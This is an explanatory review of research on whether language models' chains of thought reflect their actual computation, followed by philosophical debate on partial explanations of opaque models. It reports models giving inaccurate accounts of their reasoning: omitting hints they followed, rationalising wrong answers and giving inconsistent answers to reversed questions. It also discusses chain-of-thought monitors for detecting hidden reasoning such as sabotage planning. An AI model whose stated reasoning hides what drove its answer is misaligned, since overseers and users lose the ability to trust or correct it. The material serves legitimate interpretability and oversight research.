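The best-known tests introduce a known influence on the model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong options.

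Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2025 by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In one case, the hint for a trigonometry problem was that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at a cosine of 0.8, noted that 4/5 is 0.8, and concluded that the answer is 4.

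These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open models had followed a misleading hint, and searched the chains of thought for related words such as "professor" or "metadata". About 88% contained at least one. A keyword search misses paraphrases, but it also counts cases where the model mentions the professor without acknowledging that it followed the professor's advice. Young notes that the choice of classifier alone can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. A figure of 25% therefore applies only to the model, hints and definition used to measure it.

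### The same answer to opposite questions

Planted hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times.

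In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example, it reasoned that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, but the model did not apply the same standard to both questions.

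Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And the model had to do worse on the question where this lean leads to the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
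| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure is two pairs out of 4,834. Reasoning models did much better overall, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet got slightly worse with a larger thinking budget. It declined to answer some questions for lack of information when the budget was small, but invented reasons for a yes or a no when it was large.

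Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that a model first leans towards an answer and then writes reasons for it. Probes support this view, since they could partly detect the lean in the activations before the model had written any reasoning. But the authors acknowledge that the order of the names might instead change which facts the model recalls. A low score is limited evidence that a model's reasoning text reflects its computation, because the test only catches inconsistency. A model that gets both questions right passes even if its text doesn't reflect its computation.

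The same researchers found another kind of mismatch in hard mathematics problems. Some chains of thought reached the correct answer through a plainly illogical step that was not flagged in the text. When asked about that step in a separate run, the model classified it as illogical. The written argument can't be what made the answer correct in such a case.

### Cutting the text short

A more direct way to test whether a model depends on its chain of thought is to remove some of it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a version of this test in which researchers cut the text off after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer, that answer was settled before the remaining sentences and did not need them. Those sentences may still be faithful, since a model could settle on an answer early and then describe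 its grounds accurately.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the method to three recent open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. After every sentence i, they recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in the answer it would give at that point, and they looked for the largest single rise:

i* = the sentence with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They call this sentence the commitment boundary. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so its confidence usually jumped instead of growing steadily. The position of the jump varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma 4 often settled on its final answer after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

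To check that the boundary is real, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's texts for competition mathematics problems by up to 5 in either direction. In one version they cut the text off at the boundary and changed numbers in what remained. In the other they kept the whole text and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
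|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The first column of results is good evidence that the model uses the numbers it writes. This counts against the idea that a chain of thought only gives the model more computing time, at least on difficult mathematics. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect. This fairly describes the text as the model wrote it, even where it is full of doubts and second checks. But when half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of cases, so the model was still using that text. A check that confirms the answer doesn't change it, even though the model might have changed its answer if the check had contradicted it.

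Scalena and colleagues also discarded problems that a model solved without a chain of thought, or where the text raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so the share of unnecessary text is probably higher among all questions. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' answers to mathematics questions had minimal effect.

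### Answers that are in the activations before the text

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The first was a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, without interrupting the model's writing. The second was to cut the text short and force the model to answer. The third was a monitor, another language model that read only the text and could reply that no answer was apparent yet.

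On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the text, while the monitor needed to read much more. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the difference between the rates at which the monitor's and the probe's accuracy rose. A value near zero means that the answer became readable from the text and from the activations at about the same pace.

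| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

So on easy questions, R1 often writes as if it were still working out an answer that its activations already contain. The researchers call this performative reasoning. On hard questions, R1's text reveals the answer about as soon as its activations do. GPT-OSS falls somewhere in between. In smaller models derived from R1, the answer to an MMLU question tended to become readable in the activations later, presumably because these models stored less of the knowledge in their weights and needed the text more.

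Stopping the chain of thought as soon as the probe was confident of the answer saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer. The result also makes it less likely that the probe was detecting answers the model had not yet settled on, which is possible in principle.

Boppana and colleagues found that "aha" moments, backtracking and reconsiderations in R1's text occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so these words are more than a style picked up from human writing. Their results were inconsistent on whether the shift happens at the same point as the word. A reader can therefore take an "aha" as a sign that the answer was uncertain at some stage, but not as the moment when it changed.

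Scalena and colleagues report that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found the largest gap on easy questions. But the two experiments used different questions. Scalena and colleagues discarded every question a model could answer without a chain of thought, which removed most of the easy ones.

### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

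If only some steps in a chain of thought affect what follows, a reader has to know which ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify them. The 80 participants, all with a university degree, each answered 50 questions about chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for school arithmetic problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion made the model write a different target sentence.

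Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and none scored above 48%. A technical background, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These choices were correct 42% of the time according to the paper's summary, but 40% according to its results section, which would be 10 out of 25.

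One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Although that sentence has nothing to do with the arithmetic, without it the model would have begun with a question about what to find first.

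The experiment therefore shows that people can't predict how a model's text would continue after a deletion, but not that they misjudge which steps led to the answer. The researchers did not measure effects on the answer, and the problems were so easy that both models solved all of them. The average also combines very different scores for the two models, 37.8% on R1's texts and 20.9%, which is below chance, on Qwen3's.

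Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did measure effects on the answer, though with language models as the judges instead of people. They borrowed a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V is the probability that the model reaches its original answer if it continues from s, and Q is the same probability if it continues from s with a added. The researchers estimated both by having the model finish the text 50 times from each point. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

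In one chain of thought, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The second sentence raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign. The first had no effect, although the two sentences look equally important.

Only about 2% of the steps in texts by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were consequential. The best untrained judge reached one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. Judges trained for the task did better, but mainly on texts that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps these judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in texts with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% in texts with right ones. Mistakes may be easier to spot than the step that made a solution work.

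A solution can also depend on steps outside the 2%. If a model is practically certain to compute a subtotal correctly, writing it down barely changes the probability of the answer, so the step has an advantage near zero. Advantage identifies the points where the outcome was still open. Du and colleagues also found fewer consequential steps when they gave the model a hint. On 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, 58% of the texts contained at least one such step without a hint, and 15% did with a hint.

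Judges that read only the text also have trouble rating the overall faithfulness of a chain of thought. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a judge averages 57.5% balanced accuracy for Qwen3 on five datasets, where chance is 50%. A classifier that uses the model's internal activations averages 74.9% on the same datasets.

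### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from findings like these that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on those steps, and the steps include the causes that matter. A chain of thought that supports a hinted answer without mentioning the hint fails the third requirement. It also fails the second if the model would have given the same answer whatever the steps were.

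Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, then produces a chain of thought stating that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would look for the fault in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using chains of thought, which help people check and discuss an answer, but also to check them against the model's internal workings.

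In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network computes many things in parallel, and any short text about it must omit most of them. They ran the usual hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same texts, including one that makes the model unlearn a single written step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

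They also asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. If n sampled texts follow the hint and c of them mention it, the probability of finding at least one mention among k texts is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 came close to 0.9 with 16 texts, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in black squares that marked an option, more texts made little difference.

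Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But the measure rises with k, the number of texts sampled, if the model ever mentions the hint. If the chance of a mention were the same for every question, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would score about 0.9 with 16 texts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. Someone who read only one text would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

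Their third argument is stronger. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought, and found that part of the influence passes through the text even when the text doesn't mention the hint. The hint changes the reasons the model writes, and those reasons then help produce the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that such texts are often more than justification after the fact, and that a model may leave the hint out simply because mentioning it would not help with the task.

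This makes the text a true but selective account. Its steps did contribute to the answer, but it omits what caused those steps to be selected, much as a selector network can pass on "disappointed" and leave out "Iran". Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. It may not matter to someone checking whether an argument for a diagnosis is sound, but it misleads a doctor who wants to know whether the model reached the diagnosis independently or copied it from a referral letter, whatever researchers call the fault.

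### When the model cannot do without the text

A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to use a hint such as "the answer is A". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) that the more dangerous kinds of reasoning, such as planning sabotage, are complex enough that a model would need to write them out. It tested this argument on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, using hints that ranged from trivial to difficult.

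Earlier tests had used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that it had used the hint. METR gave the model 131 kinds of hint, including one that gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002 and another that hid it in an email exchange about a donkey eating pasta. To measure how hard a hint was, METR checked how much probability the model gave to the hinted number when it had to reply without a chain of thought.

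METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the hint, while the relaxed one requires only that it contain every major step from the hint to the answer. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims to have seen 8 times 2 in a dream, gets 16 and then adds 7. This chain of thought is unfaithful under the strict definition but faithful under the relaxed one.

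The models often failed the strict test, even on complex hints. Under the relaxed definition, METR examined 21,272 runs with hints that the models could not use without a chain of thought, and found three in which the chain of thought plausibly hid both the steps and the hint. A separate language model, which saw the problem and the chain of thought but not the hint, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a hint, and 99% even when the hint was trivial. It correctly identified 96.2% of the runs in which a model had solved the problem without using a hint.

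Scott Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In Du and colleagues' summary, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The GPQA-Diamond results are consistent with this, since R1's text and activations changed together on the hard questions.

METR's detector is the best evidence that chains of thought can be informative, but it supports a narrower use than explanation. The detector had to decide only whether a model had solved a problem or taken the answer from elsewhere. If a chain of thought contains no real solution to a difficult problem, that is suspicious even if everything in it is false. The detector would also be less useful where misconduct is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a hint, the detector would wrongly flag about 38 honest runs for each run with a hint that it caught.

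Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use them reliably. This prompt may have made the models mention the hints more often than they otherwise would. METR acknowledges that a model could need its text and still write it in a form that people can't read. Text can also help a model while misinforming readers, as in the small-scale example of the maze models whose traces described the wrong maze. METR's tests found nothing like that in large models of 2025. But larger models needed less text on MMLU, and a model that needs less text for a given task also has less need to write out its steps.

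### Summaries in place of the text

Nearly all of these experiments used the full chain of thought, which the leading commercial developers don't publish. Several companies instead show users a summary that leaves out part of the chain of thought, which already leaves out most of the activations.

Young's data suggest how much a second selection, from chain of thought to answer, can remove. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer shown to the user. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS 120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers, although 93% of its chains of thought contained a related word. Models' answers most often mentioned the hint when it was a professor's opinion, and more often omitted it when it came from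 unauthorised access to the answer key.

A summary of the reasoning is different from an answer, and a careful one could well keep the hint. But the person or model writing it has to judge which steps are worth keeping, and the judges that Du and colleagues tested did this poorly. A summary may also leave out the false starts and reversals that, in R1's case, were signs of real uncertainty. Without the original text, the user cannot find out what is missing.

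## The argument that each method shows only part of the state

Critics make a similar complaint about explanations of opaque models in general: each kind covers some stages of a computation and omits others, and readers may take it for an account of the whole. The full argument has six steps:

1. A system's output results from its internal state, which extends over several stages.
2. A heatmap, a search trace or a rationale covers only some of these stages.
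3. The same explanation therefore fits many different states.
4. So nobody can work out the internal state from such an explanation.
5. A person who cannot work out the internal state does not know why the system produced its output.
6. So none of these explanations shows people why the system produced its output.

Steps 1 to 4 establish only that each explanation shows part of the state, and the evidence for that is strong. The final conclusion also depends on step 5, and most of the dispute is about whether people need to know the whole state to know why a system did something.

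### What each method leaves out

The table lists what each method shows at its best. "Search trace" here means the log of a program that ran a search, not a log that a language model wrote.

| Stage | Heatmap | Search trace | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Shows how much each part contributed; omits how the parts combined | Shows the starting position; omits which features of it mattered | May cite parts of the input; omits how much influence they had |
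| Intermediate representations | Omits them | Omits them, apart from the preferences and values they led to | May name one, with no guarantee that the model used it |
| Weighing of options | Omits it, unless the user makes a map for each option | Shows the options tried, with visits and values; omits comparisons inside the network | May mention alternatives, with no guarantee that the model represented them |
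| Output | Explains one score | Shows the chosen move | Usually restates the answer |
| Later justification | Omits it | Omits it | Is the justification |

Heatmaps, search traces and rationales together would still not show the model's intermediate representations. In the preeclampsia case, the model's rationale correctly named the intermediate representation, but researchers could confirm this only by tracing the activations. A chain of thought also shows what the model wrote between passes, but not the activations that produced each word.

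### Three meanings of "the whole state"

The plainest meaning of "the whole state" is every stage between input and output. A complete recording of the system's values would provide that.

Some critics mean the interactions between parts, which *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* contrasts with the "first-order" information in heatmaps. In neuroscience, for example, a higher-order explanation could identify groups of brain regions that act together, while a heatmap marks only individual points in the scan. One way to measure an interaction between two parts A and B is

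interaction = S(A and B) − S(A alone) − S(B alone) + S(neither)

Suppose a model's score for preeclampsia is 0.9 when a description mentions pregnancy and high blood pressure, 0.3 with pregnancy alone, 0.1 with high blood pressure alone and 0 with neither. The interaction is the remaining 0.5, so more than half of the score comes from the combination. A heatmap can highlight both findings without showing that their combination matters. Similarly, most methods cannot tell a product of two inputs from half the sum of their squares. Listing every interaction is impractical because a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens and about 166 million groups of three.

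A recording of every stage would not include the interactions, because they concern what the model would have done with a part missing.

"The whole state" can also mean the system's overall condition, such as its confidence or its current goal. Suppose a heatmap of one photograph assigns 6 to the snow and 3 to the animal's head, and a heatmap of another assigns 0.6 and 0.3. Software that scales colours to the largest value draws the two maps identically, although the attributions in the first are ten times as large. Printing the model's probability next to the map would help show its confidence. A goal is harder to report, because nobody knows in advance which activations represent it. If a heatmap highlights a hint in the prompt, it shows that the hint mattered, but not whether the model was checking the hinted answer or constructing an argument for it.

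### How much a heatmap leaves out

Consider a language model with 80 layers that reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. The outputs of its layers contain

80 × 8,192 × 1,000 = 655,360,000 numbers

A heatmap over the prompt contains 1,000 numbers, one for each token. The count of 655 million leaves out everything the model computes within a layer. If each layer has 64 attention heads, the model also computes about 2.6 billion attention weights, because in each head every token has a weight for itself and for each earlier token.

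But the comparison exaggerates the loss, because the 655 million numbers all follow from the prompt and the weights. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, 17 bits identify each one, so about two kilobytes identify the whole prompt. A developer who has the weights can compute every layer output from those two kilobytes and save them all in a file of about 1.3 gigabytes. If a search program uses random numbers, the developer would have to save those numbers too.

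This leads to an objection to the partial-view argument. An explanation fits many states only for a reader who has no other information. A developer who has the prompt and the weights can recover the one state that occurred, but still lacks an understanding of it. Reading the 655 million numbers at one per second without stopping would take almost 21 years, and the reader would probably still not know why the model gave its answer.

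### Seeing a system and understanding it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions that are too complicated for anyone to understand from functions that a company keeps secret. Her example of a secret one is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. The developers of a deep network, by contrast, can read every weight and still not understand it. Users of a commercial language model usually have both problems, because they cannot get its activations and could not interpret them if they did.

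In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) criticise the assumption that people who can see a system can therefore know how it works and govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they list is that disclosure can hide things. An organisation that has to release its records can print so many pages that nobody finds the important one. A regulator given a file of 655 million activations could have the same problem. Ananny and Crawford also argue that looking inside a program is too narrow, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. By that standard, even the complete internal state is a partial view, because it does not include who chose the training data or what a court does with the score.

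Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware.

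A person can have any of these without the others. If a network is small enough, someone could trace every neuron's response to an image and predict the label without knowing why the network classifies images correctly or how much each neuron contributed. This person would lack functional transparency. Scientists who understand both the algorithm and the code of a balloon-borne telescope can still miss an error caused by a cosmic ray flipping a bit in its memory. They would need to know what happened during that run to find the cause.

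Creel classifies LIME's short list of symptoms behind a diagnosis as a form of functional transparency. The list covers one decision and omits how the program reached that decision. In Creel's view, a record of every step would be useless to the doctor but could help the engineers who maintain the program. The 655 million layer outputs also describe a single run. A person who had all of them would still not know the general rules, so a complete recording is not simply a better version of a heatmap.

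### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin accepts that people lack understanding, but doubts that post-hoc explanations can supply it. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. A simpler model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and its users cannot tell which ones.

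Even if a second model reproduced every output of the original, it could compute those outputs differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The simple model could reproduce a trend in the scores without using the same inputs as COMPAS.

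Rudin's best-known example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps. One shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The heatmaps show which region of the image the network uses, but not why that region counts as a dog rather than a musical instrument. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. Muşat and Andonie (2021) also warn in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* that heatmaps can be extremely similar for very different predictions.

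One photograph does not show how often maps for different classes look alike, and Grad-CAM produced different maps for the cat and the dog in a picture of both. Maps that look alike can also contain different numbers. Suppose the attributions add up to 8 for "husky" and 2 for "flute", and half of each total falls on the dog's head. The head gets 4 in one map and 1 in the other, but it has the same colour in both after each map is scaled separately. Subtracting one map from the other would show that the head contributes 3 more to "husky" than to "flute". But it would still not show what the network had detected there, such as fur or the shape of the ears, which is Rudin's main point.

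Muşat and Andonie try to cover more stages by making a Grad-CAM map for every layer and measuring how disordered each map is. This lets them follow how the network concentrates information from layer to layer. But each map only marks places in the picture and does not show what the layer represents.

Rudin's claim that an explanation "must be wrong" is too strong if it applies to every short explanation. The statement that a classifier relied on a photographer's tag to recognise horses leaves out almost the entire computation, but editing the photographs confirmed that it was true. An explanation can also match every output without being a copy of the model. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result as a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, but it does not describe the program's steps. Rudin's argument does show that no simplified model can replace the original for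 every purpose.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, repeat the argument for current networks and language models. They conclude that a second model built to explain an opaque one is either unfaithful to it or of unknown faithfulness. They want to replace explanations for users with expert checks of a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. These checks would measure performance more directly than an explanation can. But good test results hid the horse classifier's reliance on the tag, so such checks can miss a fault that an explanation reveals.

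### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. On data from Broward County in Florida, a short list of rules predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

- The person is male and 18 to 20 years old.
- The person is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior offences.
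- The person has more than three prior offences.

In all other cases the list predicts no arrest. The partial-view argument does not apply to the list, because the list is the entire computation. A judge can also see that it does not use the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS does not use this either, but Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of that.

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields, because if many different models fit a set of data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. She therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

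The case is strongest for data made up of a few meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples. To identify a bird, such a network may compare the bird's head with the head of a clay-colored sparrow from the training photographs, do the same for the throat and feathers, and add up the weighted similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, and the comparisons are part of the computation that produces the answer. But the layer that makes the comparisons sits at the end of an ordinary network. A reader can see that the network treats two heads as similar, but not which features make them so, and much of the second stage therefore remains opaque.

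Nobody has an equally good list of rules for a capable language model. Developers can build more readable parts into such a model, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B, but people who use existing models still need some form of explanation.

### Different users have different questions

Philosophers have several replies to the demand for the whole state. Zednik argues that the right explanation depends on who is asking. Adapting a framework that David Marr developed for explaining the mind, Zednik separates four questions. For a program that estimates the risk of a loan, they are:

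| Question | Who asks it | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the program do? | The teller who enters the data | The output for each set of inputs |
| Why does it do that? | The applicant, the loan officer or a regulator | The facts about applicants that the output tracks |
| How does it do that? | The engineer who has to change it | The steps between input and output |
| Where does it happen? | Usually a hardware engineer | The physical parts that carry out the steps |

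Heatmaps can help with the "what" and "why" questions. A heatmap of a handwritten digit may show that the network classified the image as a 2 because the marked pixels form a 2. Heatmaps don't answer the "how" question. Zednik imagines a loan program that combines several facts about an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme into a learned category resembling "foolhardy". An engineer who wants to change the program's behaviour would need to find that category, but a heatmap over the application form would not show it.

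This reply weakens the claim that everyone needs the whole state, since a teller clearly does not. But regulators may need more than Zednik's division suggests. Suppose a heatmap gives a large attribution to an applicant's home address and none to the place of birth. The network could have used the address to represent that the applicant was probably born abroad, and then raised the risk for that reason. The answer to the "why" question would then depend on this intermediate representation, and a regulator who saw only the heatmap might clear a program that discriminates. The applicant also cannot safely treat a heatmap as advice on what to change, since the impossibility theorem rules out any general guarantee of that kind.

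### Human explanations are selective too

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other. People rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They select a few causes, based partly on what they think the listener already believes.

Explanations are also contrastive. A person who asks why P happened usually means why P happened rather than Q, where Q is what they expected. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that people tend to ask such questions when something seems abnormal. As *Explainable AI* (2017) points out, an answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases, so it can be complete even if nobody knows all the causes of P.

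In the preeclampsia case, suppose a doctor asks why the model suggested checking for visual disturbances rather than decreased appetite. A good answer is that the model represented preeclampsia more strongly than disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. This one-sentence answer leaves out nearly all the activations, which is strong evidence that explaining an output doesn't require the whole state. But the answer draws on the second and third stages, which a heatmap omits. A short explanation can be enough, as long as it covers the stage where the difference arose.

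*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies the same principles to robots that plan their actions. The explanation should include only details that matter to the user, given what the user believes about the robot. For example, if a robot takes the longer of two corridors because the shorter one is blocked, and the user does not know this, the robot needs to mention only the blockage. This works when the designers can select from an explicit description of what the robot's plan depends on. They usually have no such description for a trained network.

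People accept selective explanations from each other, but this does not show that they should accept them from a model. A listener fills the gaps in another person's explanation with knowledge of how people usually think. Someone who fills the gaps in a network's explanation the same way may get them wrong, like a reader who believes that Claude carried the 1.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares AI systems with human experts, who often perform well without being able to explain fully how. People who accept this limit in experts need a reason to be more sceptical of equally limited explanations of AI systems. The comparison needs care, because an expert's record can justify trust in the expert's judgments without showing that the expert's explanations are accurate, and the same is true of a model's record.

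### Useful distortions

An explanation can distort a model as well as omit parts of it, and philosophers of science defend this too. Scientists often use idealisations, deliberate distortions that simplify a theory. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies to Rudin that falsehood alone is not the problem. The London Underground map draws winding tunnels as straight lines, which is partly why it is useful.

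Sullivan's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, with R as a constant. It assumes that the particles do not interact, which is false. A more accurate equation adds corrections for the interactions:

PV / (nRT) = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. When the gas is thin, n/V is small and the corrections almost vanish, so the simple law is accurate and also shows that the interactions hardly matter. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists need a different law. Sullivan adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's account, in which an idealisation succeeds if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

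A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed this test in 2021. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the limit was later removed. The simplification might have been harmless for someone studying only pollution right next to a road.

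LIME's weighted sum is also a simplification. It could be a good idealisation if the curves and interactions it omits made no difference to the decision. But Sullivan finds that leading methods of this kind often fail, and cites tests in which even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. The defence therefore shows that a distorted explanation can be legitimate, but its legitimacy still has to be established for each method.

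### When selection misleads

These replies make step 5 of the argument implausible as a general rule, since people can know why a system did something without knowing its whole state. They also suggest a better criticism, which is that a selective explanation misleads when knowing about an omitted stage would change the reader's conclusion and nothing signals the omission.

Whether an omission matters depends on the question. A heatmap of the pregnant woman's case might correctly show that blood pressure influenced the answer. A doctor who wanted to know only that would not need to see that the model had represented preeclampsia. But the doctor would be wrong to conclude from the map that the model had represented no other diagnosis, because it had also represented gallbladder disease. The regulator in the loan example would also reach a different conclusion after seeing what the network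 had inferred from the address.

Some kinds of explanation make their omissions easier to notice than others. In a search trace, an informed reader can tell from a visit count of five that the program hardly examined a move. A heatmap cannot show that two words mattered only together, and a dim region looks the same whether it had no influence or the method failed to detect its influence. Written rationales are the worst because a fluent paragraph reads as if it were complete. Developers could add a note on what an explanation omits, which would make readers more cautious but would not supply what is missing.

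A reader who has only the explanation cannot check whether an omission matters. Someone has to examine the omitted stage, at least in a sample of cases, and find out how often including it would have changed the answer to the reader's question.

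## Methods that read the internal state directly

Researchers have to read activations to examine the stage that heatmaps, search traces and rationales all omit. They have several methods for this, but none covers everything. The language model in the earlier example has 80 layers, so it produces 80,000 lists of numbers for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one for each token at each layer.

| Method | What one use normally covers | Result |
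|---|---|---|
| Probe | One list, or an average of several | A score for one concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | One list | A few active features out of many thousands |
| Attribution graph | Many layers and tokens, for one output | A diagram of features and their effects on each other |
| Natural language autoencoder | One list | A few short paragraphs |
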